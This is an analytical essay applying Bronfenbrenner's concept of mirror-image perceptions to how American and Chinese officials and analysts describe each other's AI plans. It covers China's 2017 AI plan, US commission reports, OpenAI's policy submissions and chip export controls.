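# Mirror-image perceptions in American and Chinese framings of the AI race

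## What a mirror-image perception is

A mirror-image perception is a pattern in which each of two rivals sees itself as peaceful and defensive and the other as aggressive. The term dates from the Cold War, when an American psychologist applied it to the United States and the Soviet Union. It also fits much of what American and Chinese officials and analysts now write about each other's plans for artificial intelligence (AI).

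Many Americans treat a plan that China's State Council issued in 2017 as proof of a bid for dominance. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, as US director of national intelligence, told lawmakers that Beijing aimed to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, a date that goes back to that plan, according to Lokmat Times' *China eyes AI dominance, Taiwan leverage* (2026). Chinese analysts, in turn, cite a November 2024 recommendation from a commission that advises Congress on China. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, so the comparison does not sound defensive in Beijing.

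People can even criticize a rival for wanting to lead in AI while setting the same goal for their own country. In the summary of testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, described China as an adversary with "grand ambitions" to overtake the United States and asked for new government offices to carry out "the President's mandate for AI dominance".

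### Bronfenbrenner in the Soviet Union

The idea came from Urie Bronfenbrenner, a psychologist at Cornell University who also co-founded Head Start, the American preschool programme. Born in Moscow in 1917, he reached the United States just before his sixth birthday without a word of English. His parents went on speaking Russian at home on purpose, as he recalled in an interview with Elder (1998), in *Urie Bronfenbrennner*. When he returned to the Soviet Union as a visiting scientist, he could therefore talk to people without an interpreter. İçil (2016), in *Two worlds, Urie Bronfenbrenner*, dates the first visit to 1960. (In the interview the two men settled on about 1962, which cannot be right, since Bronfenbrenner published his findings in 1961.)

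He went expecting to hear a distorted account of the United States, and he heard one. What he had not expected was to recognise it. The Russians' picture of Americans was "curiously similar to our view of them—a mirror image", in a passage quoted by Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College Press. In his article, "The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations", Bronfenbrenner set out five beliefs that people in each country held about the other:

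- They are the aggressors.
- Their government exploits and deludes its people.
- Most of their people do not really support the regime.
- They cannot be trusted.
- Their policy verges on madness.

Both sides' grievances had a basis in fact. An American who held the first belief could point to Soviet tanks in Budapest in 1956, and a Russian could point to American air bases within reach of the Soviet border. The resemblance was in how people on each side interpreted such facts.

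Two stories show how this works on a small scale. Bronfenbrenner told the first in the *Saturday Review* in 1963, and Residua's *Young Trees* (1983) reprints it. An American schoolchild asked him why the Russians had trees along a road. He put the question to the class. One child said the trees stopped people from seeing what was going on beyond the road, and another said that planting them made work for prisoners. He then asked why some American roads had trees. The children said the trees were for shade and to keep the dust down.

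In the second story, Bronfenbrenner was himself the object of suspicion. Soviet officials and colleagues kept asking where and when he was born, and their manner changed when he answered. A friend eventually explained, Bronfenbrenner told Elder, that they thought he was lying, because Jews could not legally live in Moscow in April 1917. His answer was true, and the reason was ordinary: his father was a doctor who knew about epidemics, the city needed one, and the authorities had more or less ordered him there with his pregnant wife.

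Bronfenbrenner's article is weak evidence about two whole populations. He spoke to people he happened to meet, in a country where citizens might have good reason to give a foreign stranger the official line, and he had no matching interviews with Americans. His article therefore doesn't show what share of either public held the five beliefs, or how firmly. He was no apologist for his hosts, though, and told Elder that he could not stand the Soviet violation of individualism. The article gave later researchers a hypothesis, and a name for it, from an unusually well-placed observer.

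### The four cells

A two-by-two grid called "4 Ways of Seeing" makes the pattern easier to spot. Its four cells cover how we see ourselves, how we see them, how they see us, and how they see themselves. Until 2020 the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, taught the exercise in a course on red teaming, the practice of challenging one's own side's assumptions, partly by thinking as an adversary would. Following the instructions in UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook*, a group names the two parties, draws the grid, fills in one cell at a time, and then looks for points where the parties agree, clash or may misunderstand each other.

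For the AI race, with the pattern at full strength, the completed grid would look like this:

| | The United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| In American eyes | Defensive: protecting a lead that keeps a dangerous technology in safe hands | Aggressive: seeking to displace the United States and dominate |
| In Chinese eyes | Aggressive: seeking to hold China down and dominate | Defensive: developing its economy and guarding against pressure |

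The matching cells are on the diagonals. Americans see themselves much as the Chinese see themselves, and both views are flattering. Americans see China much as the Chinese see the United States, and both views are hostile. If the two countries agreed about the facts, the cells would match down the columns instead, because Americans and Chinese would give roughly the same account of each country.

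Abbe finds mirror-image perceptions in US-China relations generally, not only over AI. Officials and writers in each country describe the other's actions as expansionist, escalatory, revisionist and exploitative of third countries. Each side sees itself as benevolent, transparent and rational, and assumes that outsiders should see it that way too.

The grid simplifies a lot, as UFMCS warns its students. Disputes seldom have only two parties, and filling in the cells properly takes research. Each cell also groups together people who disagree, sometimes sharply. A completed grid can show that the two sides' views match, but not that they are wrong. Some analysts of the US–China case argue that the symmetry is false because one side's fears are much better founded than the other's.

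### Mirror-imaging is a different error

Mirror-imaging is a different concept with a similar name. It means assuming that the other side thinks as one does oneself. *Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis* ranks it as the most common trap that comes from an analyst's own personality. The standard work on such traps is *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, in which Heuer (1999) drew on articles written for colleagues at the CIA between 1978 and 1986. Without using the term, the UFMCS handbook describes how people take comfort in the familiar and suppose that others, even on the far side of the world, share their beliefs and tendencies.

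In a mirror-image perception, two parties each see a stark contrast between their own decency and the other's malice. Their views are alike, but only someone who compares them notices this. Mirror-imaging, by contrast, is a mistake one analyst can make alone, by overestimating how similar the other side is to their own.

Suppose an American analyst reads that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and concludes that Beijing is racing to build AGI, because that is what leading would mean to people in San Francisco. Without evidence of what China means by leading, the analyst has assumed an American goal. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified at the same House hearing as Mahmood that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to make use of AI across the board, from chips to applications. If Chan is right, mirror-imaging has made China's plans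 look more like a bid for supremacy than they are, and so has contributed to a mirror-image perception.

It can also lead analysts to underrate a real threat when they want to avoid conflict and assume that foreign leaders do too.

Authors mix up the two terms in both directions, so readers have to check which meaning an author intends. The Heritage Foundation's *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, which dates from the START arms talks of the early 1980s, uses "mirror image" for a fallacy that leads American diplomats to misjudge how Soviet leaders normally behave, which is close to mirror-imaging. Abbe uses "mirror imaging" for the pattern that Bronfenbrenner described.

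### The security dilemma

Hostile pictures of a rival matter partly because governments act on them. The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, explains why acting on them can be so harmful. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, so the other responds in kind.

Suppose the government of country A worries about attacks on its power grid and pays for AI models that find flaws in software, intending to use them for defence. Officials in country B can see the spending and perhaps the models, but not A's motives, and a model that finds flaws can help an attacker as well as a defender. No higher authority will protect B if its officials guess wrong, so they plan for a possible attack and fund models of their own. Officials in A now face a more capable country B, so they spend again. After several rounds,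 both countries have spent a great deal and neither is safer, although neither government wanted to attack.

This can happen even when officials on both sides are sensible and well informed. B's officials might think A is probably harmless and still hedge. If A's officials understood that, they could look for ways to reassure B, such as opening some of their work to inspection or not pursuing the projects that alarm B most.

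A mirror-image perception removes that understanding. If A's officials think their own peaceful aims are obvious to everyone, they see no reason for B to be afraid and conclude that B is acting out of ambition. They read B's precautions as hostility and answer with another increase. B's officials, equally sure of their own innocence, read that increase as hostility too. Bronfenbrenner warned in 1961 that such distortions could become self-fulfilling prophecies.

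The assumption of obvious good intent appears in ordinary talk about AI. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reports an interview with Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission behind the Manhattan Project recommendation. Asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but first said that most people would rather the United States had the capability: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." Many American readers would find this obvious, but a Chinese official deciding how to respond to such a programme cannot base that decision on it.

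Frightened governments can also act very aggressively. Jervis (1988) argued in *War and Misperception* that states are much more likely to go to war because of what they expect to happen if they do not fight than because victory attracts them. Austria and Germany attacked in 1914 largely because they believed events were moving against them, and Japan made a similar calculation in 1941, though the countries they attacked had little reason to care whether they acted from fear or ambition.

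But the security dilemma does not explain every rivalry. Jervis pointed out that underestimating hostility has led to war, as has overestimating it. The British and French appeasers misread Hitler, and had they understood him they would have fought much earlier, while the balance of power favoured them. Reassurance may calm a frightened rival, but it can give an expansionist one time to prepare. Telling the two apart is difficult because, as Jervis noted, a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even after the fact, with all the records open.

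### Track II dialogues and problem-solving workshops

Serving officials who negotiate in public have positions to defend, so they seldom get far in asking how their own conduct looks to the other side. Two kinds of unofficial meeting give people more room to ask. One is the Track II dialogue, in which experts and former officials from rival states talk unofficially; Track I is ordinary diplomacy between governments. Track II participants cannot commit their governments to anything, which leaves them freer to try out ideas, and some of them pass on what they hear to people in office.

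A problem-solving workshop is smaller and has a narrower purpose. Members of rival groups meet in private, usually for a few days, to analyse their conflict together with facilitators' help, but they do not bargain. John Burton, a former Australian diplomat, pioneered the method in London in the 1960s, and the social psychologist Herbert Kelman spent decades developing it with Israelis and Palestinians.

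A class made up only of American officers has to rely on reading and guesswork to fill in the two cells of the four-cell grid that describe how the Chinese see things. If the class includes Chinese participants, they can object that an entry is wrong.

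## How Americans read China's AI plans

American officials and executives who warn that China means to dominate AI tend to rely, directly or indirectly, on one document, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, released it on 20 July 2017. Twelve days later, four specialists on Chinese technology policy published a complete English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). English readers have therefore been able to compare the warnings with the text for more than nine years.

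### What the State Council wrote

Most of the plan concerns ordinary administration. The drafters wanted smart fisheries and orchards, software to help courts analyse cases, devices for looking after the elderly at home, and programming lessons in schools. The goals that made the plan famous take up much less room. They come in three steps:

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | In step with the most advanced countries | Some technologies and applications world-leading | Theory, technology and applications world-leading; China the world's primary centre of AI innovation |
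| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations, in some areas | First AI laws; ability to assess and control safety | A fuller system of laws, norms and policies |

A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion in 2017. The targets are for the industry's size, and the plan contains no figure for state spending.

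The plan's drafters plainly wanted China to lead in AI. The plan calls for building a "first-mover advantage" and, by 2030, "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, a vice minister of science and technology, called the plan a major step towards making the country a global leader in science and technology. The plan never names the United States, but to become the world's primary centre of AI, China would have to pass whichever country holds that place now.

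The plan raises security early and often. It describes China's position in national security and international competition as "more complex" and says the country must therefore treat AI as a matter of national strategy. One of its six main tasks is military-civil fusion, China's policy of linking its civilian and defence industries and research (the translators call it "military-civilian integration"). The single paragraph on this task calls for regular contact between universities, companies and military suppliers. It also calls for AI to support command decisions, wargaming and defence equipment, and for every kind of AI technology to move quickly into "the field of national defense innovation". Elsewhere, the plan asks civilian and military researchers to share the new research platforms.

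China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan expresses the hope that AI will help the authorities "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so keep society stable. This passage openly describes the kind of surveillance that worries some Americans.

Yet the drafters justified all this by pointing to other countries. The "major developed countries", they wrote, had made AI a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, were bringing out plans for core technology, talent and standards, and were "trying to seize the initiative". They wrote that China had fallen behind. It lacked major original results in theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software, and it had far too few first-rate researchers. Read this way, the plan is an attempt to catch up with rivals who moved first, but the drafters also wanted China to "firmly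 seize the strategic initiative" itself.

### AlphaGo and the American reports of 2016

The developed country the drafters had most in mind was probably the United States. In October 2016, nine months before the State Council's plan, the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI and a federal strategy for AI research. The timing is consistent with this, but the plan doesn't mention either document, and China's government had started earlier.

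*"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a Chinese national AI plan from May 2016, five months before the White House reports. It was part of a campaign to spread the internet through the economy, and aimed to support start-ups and find new sources of growth. The drafters of China's 2017 AI plan named it as one of the foundations for the new plan.

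The other usual explanation is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's top player, Ke Jie, in May 2017 at Wuzhen, near Shanghai. That November, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, said the Wuzhen games interested him less than the fact that "all the top computer science people from China had shown up" (*Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017). The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, later drew the same connection. According to its *Draft Final Report* (2021), the computer's victory at Go "shocked other nations into action" but did not have that effect in the United States.

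The timing makes it plausible that AlphaGo spurred China's AI plans. The Chinese government issued its 2016 plan two months after the first match and its 2017 plan less than two months after the second, against Ke Jie. But the 2017 plan is so long that officials must have started work on it before that match, and its text does not mention AlphaGo. China's technology companies were also investing in AI before the matches and the White House report. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that these companies had invested heavily well before the state set any targets. American advances probably added urgency to the plan, but there is much less evidence that they shaped its contents.

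### Schmidt's summary

Schmidt described the plan to an audience from government, business and universities. He had read it, he told them, and it was "pretty simple". China would have caught up by 2020 and moved ahead of the United States by 2025, and by 2030 it would "dominate the industries of AI". (He also said the plan had come out a month before. It had been nearly four.)

Schmidt's line for 2020 is a fair paraphrase. For 2025, the State Council aimed for *some* technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level, but Schmidt dropped the "some" and turned the aim into superiority over the United States. For 2030, he turned leading into dominating. In the English translation of the plan, "dominant" and "dominated" occur only in passages about the role of the market.

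Schmidt left out the developed countries that had moved first and the list of things China lacked. Including them would have weakened a speech meant to shake Americans out of complacency. He wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research and visas for foreign computer scientists, and he compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led to the creation of NASA. He said he didn't care whether Americans acted out of fear or a wish to lead.

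His own forecast was much milder than his summary. When asked where things would stand in five years, he said the two countries would "kind of be at the same level, possibly". He also told the audience that it would be crazy to underrate the Chinese. But he asked, "Weren't we the ones in charge of AI dominance here in our country?" He saw American dominance as normal but was alarmed that China wanted the same position.

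### The National Security Commission on AI

Schmidt went on to chair the NSCAI, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice chair. In the January 2021 draft of their report, the commissioners cited the DigiChina translation directly and wrote that since 2017 China had set goals and strategies with timelines, resources and "committed leadership to lead the world in AI by 2030". Their description is closer to the text than Schmidt's earlier summary.

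In their next sentence, they went further and wrote that China was carrying out "a centrally-directed systematic plan to extract AI knowledge from abroad" through espionage, recruitment, technology transfer and investment. Some of this has a basis in the 2017 plan, which offered help to Chinese companies that wanted to buy foreign firms or open research centres abroad, and recommended using the Thousand Talents programme to recruit leading scientists from overseas. The plan does not mention espionage. A government would hardly include it in a published document, so that charge has to rest on other evidence.

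The draft omits the passages in which the State Council explained its plan by referring to other countries. The commissioners also contrasted American companies, which compete for market share and are "not instruments of state power", with Chinese "national champion" firms that advance the state's priorities. They did not mention that the State Council had made "market-dominant" one of the plan's basic principles and had left the choice of technology mainly to companies, although readers may doubt how far Beijing honours that principle.

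By its final report, NSCAI had turned the 2017 plan into a general statement about Chinese resolve. The *Final Report Executive Summary* describes China as "organized, resourced, and determined to win this contest". In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that they took seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States within a decade.

The commissioners presented their own proposals as protection, titling the first half of their report "Defending America in the AI Era". Across the report, they asked the government to make the armed forces ready to use AI by 2025, to double civilian funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. In their conclusion, they justified acting at once by citing the "significant first-mover advantages" that AI confers. The State Council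 had used almost the same phrase for the same purpose in the opening paragraph of its plan.

The commission gave a reason for treating the two ambitions differently. NSCAI's *Chapter 9* lists many Chinese achievements in research and business, and then remarks that none of them would be a security concern if the country were not run by "a single-party authoritarian regime" hostile to American interests. On this view the plan's exact wording matters rather little, because the commissioners are alarmed by who would hold the lead. They pointed to China's use of AI to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the country's far west, and to monitor citizens generally. Quoting the plan more carefully would not have answered that concern, which is a judgement about the Chinese government's conduct. The plan's own sentence about watching the public mood lends that judgement some support.

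The commissioners were also less hostile to China than their summary of the plan might suggest. They rejected "China-style 'military-civil fusion'" for the United States, warned against cutting all research ties, and proposed a regular high-level dialogue with China on emerging technology.

### OpenAI's submission to the White House

By 2025 Americans could refer to the plan just by its final date, 2030. In March of that year OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs, warned in the cover letter that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and, later in the letter, "determined to become the global leader by 2030".

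Lehane cited no source for either statement. The date matches the State Council's, and "overtake us" is a reasonable inference from a goal of world leadership, since the United States was ahead. "Determined" goes further, because it implies that a target in an eight-year-old plan is the party's settled intention. The submission includes nothing else from the plan, not even the passage on military-civil fusion, which would have helped the argument.

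Lehane headed the letter with a sentence from one of Donald Trump's executive orders, on the American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global dominance". (The order itself has "global AI dominance".) He objected to a Chinese bid for leadership directly beneath this American commitment to dominance, and evidently saw nothing awkward in doing so. For OpenAI, the difference was that American-led AI would be democratic and Chinese-led AI authoritarian.

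The company also had commercial reasons to stress the danger. It asked for relief from state AI laws, quicker permits for data centres and power lines, more government business and the right to train models on copyrighted work. It argued that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data they like and Americans cannot rely on fair use. The fear may be sincere, but it appears in a lobbying document, so it is weaker evidence about Beijing than an assessment by someone with nothing to gain.

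In October OpenAI (2025) wrote again, this time about electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and OpenAI described the Chinese build-out as momentum gained "in pursuit of its goal to overtake the US". The difference matters because data centres need power. But China would probably have expanded its capacity without that goal, since its factories and cities also need electricity and the 2017 plan contains no target for generating capacity.

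### A list of aims for others to pursue

Other Western specialists think Americans usually misunderstand what kind of document the plan is. Ding (2018), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared China's ambitions with other countries' strategies, and its expectations with the actual size of its industry. He argued that Beijing gives guidance while ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments pursue their own interests. Matt Sheehan, an American who studies Chinese technology policy, has similarly argued that the plan works largely as a signal to ambitious local officials, who then compete to attract AI companies with subsidies, office space and contracts.

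Much in the plan supports them. Its chapter on implementation gives the Ministry of Science and Technology an office to advance the plan, and directs officials to divide up the tasks, assign each to a responsible body, and draw up yearly schedules. Much of the actual planning was therefore still to come. The plan also directs officials to make full use of existing funds and seek more from investors and companies. It encourages cities to run trials and build industrial parks suited to their strengths, so that others can copy what works.

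Ministries then wrote plans of their own. DigiChina's *Translation* gives one that the industry ministry issued in December 2017, covering 2018 to 2020. The government was joining an AI boom at least as much as it was starting one. Two months after that plan, Triolo (one of the translators of the State Council's plan) and Goodrich described the bureaucracy as "lurching into motion" behind companies that had moved first. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), the translators' own commentary, similarly describes a country where seemingly every mid-sized technology company wanted to show off a self-driving car and advertisements on the Shanghai metro offered English lessons taught by AI.

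The NSCAI also noticed the variety, describing in its ninth chapter "a constellation of AI plans for government ministries, universities, and companies". But it drew the opposite conclusion, that China had moved faster and with more determination than the United States. The two camps agree that there are many plans and many actors, but differ over how far Beijing can coordinate them.

Gregory Allen, an American defence analyst, can be quoted for either side. He made four trips to China for conferences on AI and met senior officials, military researchers and executives. In his account for CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, he cautioned that China's AI leadership is "a large population with diversity in its views". But the NSCAI draft quotes a harsher passage from his work. Allen wrote there that the state lets favoured companies such as SenseTime, which makes face-recognition software,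 dominate their fields in exchange for extensive cooperation with the security services.

If that is right, companies and localities can compete while Beijing keeps considerable central control where security is at stake. Ding and Sheehan better explain how the plan works, and their account is evidence against the view that Beijing is carrying out a single programme step by step. It is much weaker evidence of what Beijing wants, because a government can sincerely aim to lead the world and still have to rely on mayors and start-ups to get there.

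### The documents of 2025

Beijing's newer documents emphasise using AI more than leading in it. The State Council's "AI+" programme of August 2025 is meant to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods and public services, with a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030. Its drafters saw it as a programme for growth and better services, which is roughly how Chan, the Brookings specialist, described Chinese policy to Congress. OpenAI had already taken a darker view of Chinese adoption in its March 2025 submission. It listed "public administration, security, and military" as areas where China was pursuing ambitious targets, and urged the US government to adopt AI faster in response.

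A month before AI+, China had published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. It describes AI as an international public good and offers cooperation, especially to developing countries. The White House had released its own AI Action Plan three days earlier, telling American officials to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI.

China and OpenAI each describe their own AI exports as help and the other's as a means of control. China was already offering to help poorer countries in 2017, when the State Council proposed joint research centres and wider use of AI along the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. OpenAI predicted that China would use the same programme to spread its AI systems "by coercing countries" that need technology and money. The company proposed getting as much of the world as possible to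 build on "democratic AI", and coordinating global bans on equipment from firms aligned with the Communist Party, such as Huawei's chips.

Americans still cite the 2030 deadline despite these newer texts. Gabbard repeated it to lawmakers in March 2026, nearly nine years after China set it.

### Self-reliance and the chip-making machine

In October 2025 the Communist Party's leaders published their recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They asked for much greater self-reliance in science and technology, and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a few fields, including chips. "Self-reliance" is a defensive word because it suggests a country that others might cut off, and by then the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

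Two months later, the same effort appeared under a very different name in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The article reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of "what Washington has spent years trying to prevent", a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print tiny circuits on silicon. Chipmakers need these machines to make the most advanced AI chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them.

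The prototype dated from early 2025 and could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip, according to the summary of the report in Asia Times. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country.

Those sources made the comparison with the atomic bomb because of the secrecy and the way the state had marshalled science and industry. Reuters put the comparison in its headline. Semafor's headline, *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), added the word "AI", which turned a project to build chip-making equipment into an AI project. A reader who saw only that headline might well suppose that China had a crash programme to build a decisive AI system, which was not what Reuters had found.

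Neither name fits very well. A lithography machine is not a weapon, although the chips it makes can go into weapons as well as phones and data centres. "Self-reliance" is an odd description of a machine that former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built with parts from older ASML models, as Semafor noted. American restrictions made the effort urgent, but they don't explain all of it. Beijing already wanted to fix its weakness in high-end chips, which the State Council had listed in 2017, years before Washington imposed its broad controls on AI chips.

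The sources' comparison had a recent American precedent in the Manhattan Project recommendation of a year earlier.

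## How Chinese analysts and officials read American AI policy

Chinese military writers were watching American AI long before a Washington commission proposed a Manhattan Project for it. In 1988 Qian Xiaojiang described military decision-support software, noted how fast the Americans were developing it, and told Chinese colleagues to "have some sense of urgency" about studying it.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, examines 140 articles, of which Qian's is the earliest. The sample includes every article up to 2022 in China's largest academic database whose title contains both "intelligent" and "military". Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, and most worked for military institutes, universities or companies. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which is named more often than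 all other countries combined.

### Anxiety and admiration before 2023

Few Chinese authors followed Qian until 2015. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US defence secretary, announced what became the Third Offset strategy, a plan to keep the American military ahead through new technology, including AI. Hagel presented it as the defence of a shrinking lead, saying that the United States could no longer take its dominance at sea, in the air and in space for granted, and that China and Russia were investing heavily to counter it.

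In 2017, Wang Li, who worked for a state-owned defence electronics company, saw the same strategy as an American attempt to "widen the gap with potential opponents". Wang wrote that China urgently needed to catch up because "being backward means being under the control of others".

AlphaGo's victories at Go alarmed these writers too. The most cited of the 140 articles explains how the program worked and what similar software might do for commanders. Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, warned elsewhere that an army that fell behind in AI might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

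But these writers also admired the United States. They borrowed American terms and operational ideas, followed Pentagon projects closely, and measured China's progress against America's. They generally hoped to narrow the gap and said little about overtaking the United States. Some thought China also trailed Israel and Russia in putting military AI to practical use. In the same years, American executives and former officials warned that China was winning the AI race or had already won it.

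The sample leans towards enthusiasts, since people who doubt the value of military AI seldom write articles about it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were unusual in warning that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". All the articles are public, and none states official policy. An engineer at a defence company also has a reason to stress how far behind China is, as OpenAI did when it described China as close behind.

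The Lancaster study probably overstates American influence when it describes the 2017 plan as a swift imitation of the White House reports of October 2016, since China already had a national AI plan by then. The evidence for anxiety is stronger, because the writers repeatedly expressed it themselves to Chinese readers.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the machines for making them. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge, said the department wanted to keep "sensitive technologies with military applications" away from China's armed forces, intelligence agencies and security services. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, often described the approach as a small yard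 with a high fence. In April 2023 he called the controls "tailored measures" and denied that they were a technology blockade.

China's Foreign Ministry rejected this account within a day of the announcement. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the United States was abusing export controls to hobble Chinese companies and preserve its hegemony in science and technology. In December 2022 China brought a case at the World Trade Organization, and its commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to cover protectionism. The following March, Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were engaged in all-round containment and suppression of China. His complaint went beyond chips, but the chip controls were the most conspicuous recent example.

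Chinese officials had some grounds for doubting that the controls were narrow. The rules covered the whole country, so a Chinese hospital or online retailer that wanted the best chips needed a licence just as an arms manufacturer did. American officials replied that, because of military-civil fusion, they could not count on a civilian buyer to keep the chips from the army.

Sullivan himself had also given a broader reason three weeks before the rules appeared, at a conference held by a think tank that Eric Schmidt had founded after the NSCAI closed. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The NSCAI had asked for a lead of at least two generations. Sullivan's aim had no upper limit, and it concerned China's progress in general as well as its weapons.

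"Containment" is still an exaggeration if it means cutting China off, as the United States tried to do with the Soviet Union. Chinese companies could still buy most kinds of chips, and US-China trade in goods reached a record in 2022. The word fits American policy on advanced computing much better than it fits the relationship as a whole.

### The Manhattan Project recommendation

The call for a Manhattan Project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress set up in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. Party leaders in Congress choose its twelve members, who can hold hearings and give advice but cannot spend money on programmes or make policy.

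USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its 2024 report, opens with a list of recommendations. In the first, the commissioners advised Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that it would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of the definition is much more demanding, since a system could equal most people at everything and still fall well short of a leading physicist.

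They asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, in pursuit of "U.S. AGI leadership". They also asked that the defence secretary assign a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, to items that AI developers need, which would oblige suppliers to fill those orders before others.

The commissioners presented all this as a late response to a race China had already been running for decades. They wrote that American policy had for years been "inadequately responsive to China's technology policies and ambitions", and that China "has long sought dominance in emerging technologies".

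The commissioners offered very little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Their key findings on AI describe Chinese work on economic growth, unmanned systems, data processing, military decisions and "cognitive warfare", but do not mention AGI. They judge China's success to be mixed and put the United States ahead in AI models. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters when the report came out that China was "racing towards AGI", but Chan, the Brookings specialist, later told Congress that it was not.

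The commissioners knew how American policy looked from Beijing. They traced China's technology policy partly to "fear of being dominated by technologically superior foreign powers", and noted that in March 2023 the State Council had cited external "containment" as a reason to speed up self-reliance. But they kept that word in quotation marks and did not discuss how a country with that fear would respond to an American crash programme. The chapter itself would have given officials in Beijing who had thought little about AGI good reason to pay attention to it.

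They also used history unevenly. They cited Project 596, the programme that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964, as an early case of Chinese "techno-nationalism", but did not apply that label to the American bomb programme, on which they wanted Congress to model a new project.

Congress did not create the programme in the year that followed, but the executive branch took up the comparison. In May 2025 the Department of Energy, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, said on social media that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win.

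### "Winning the Race"

The AI Action Plan that the White House released on 23 July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. Its introduction begins by describing AI as a race in which the United States seeks "global dominance", so readers don't have to infer that aim, as Schmidt did from China's 2017 plan. Near the front, the plan quotes President Trump's defensive argument that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance because "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies".

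Much of the plan is about lighter regulation, more data centres and more electricity. Its foreign policy section proposes selling American AI systems to friendly countries and enforcing the chip controls more strictly. The plan describes denying adversaries advanced computing as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". In 2022, the Commerce Department had justified the controls on security grounds. By adding competition, the White House came closer to the motive that Beijing had alleged from the start, though a reason given in 2025 cannot prove what officials intended in 2022.

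Three days after the plan appeared, Chinese Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, though he did not name the United States.

In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy wrote that American officials first described AI as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition, and finally as a national security priority. In Xiao's view, the call to win the race showed that they had turned questions of efficiency and innovation into questions of national power. Xiao wrote that many in China believe that behind the security argument "lies a strategic intent to contain China's development".

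Xiao describes the American documents fairly but gives a one-sided history, omitting that the State Council had tied AI to national security in its 2017 plan, eight years before *Winning the Race*. American readers of that plan had similarly left out its passages on what other countries were doing.

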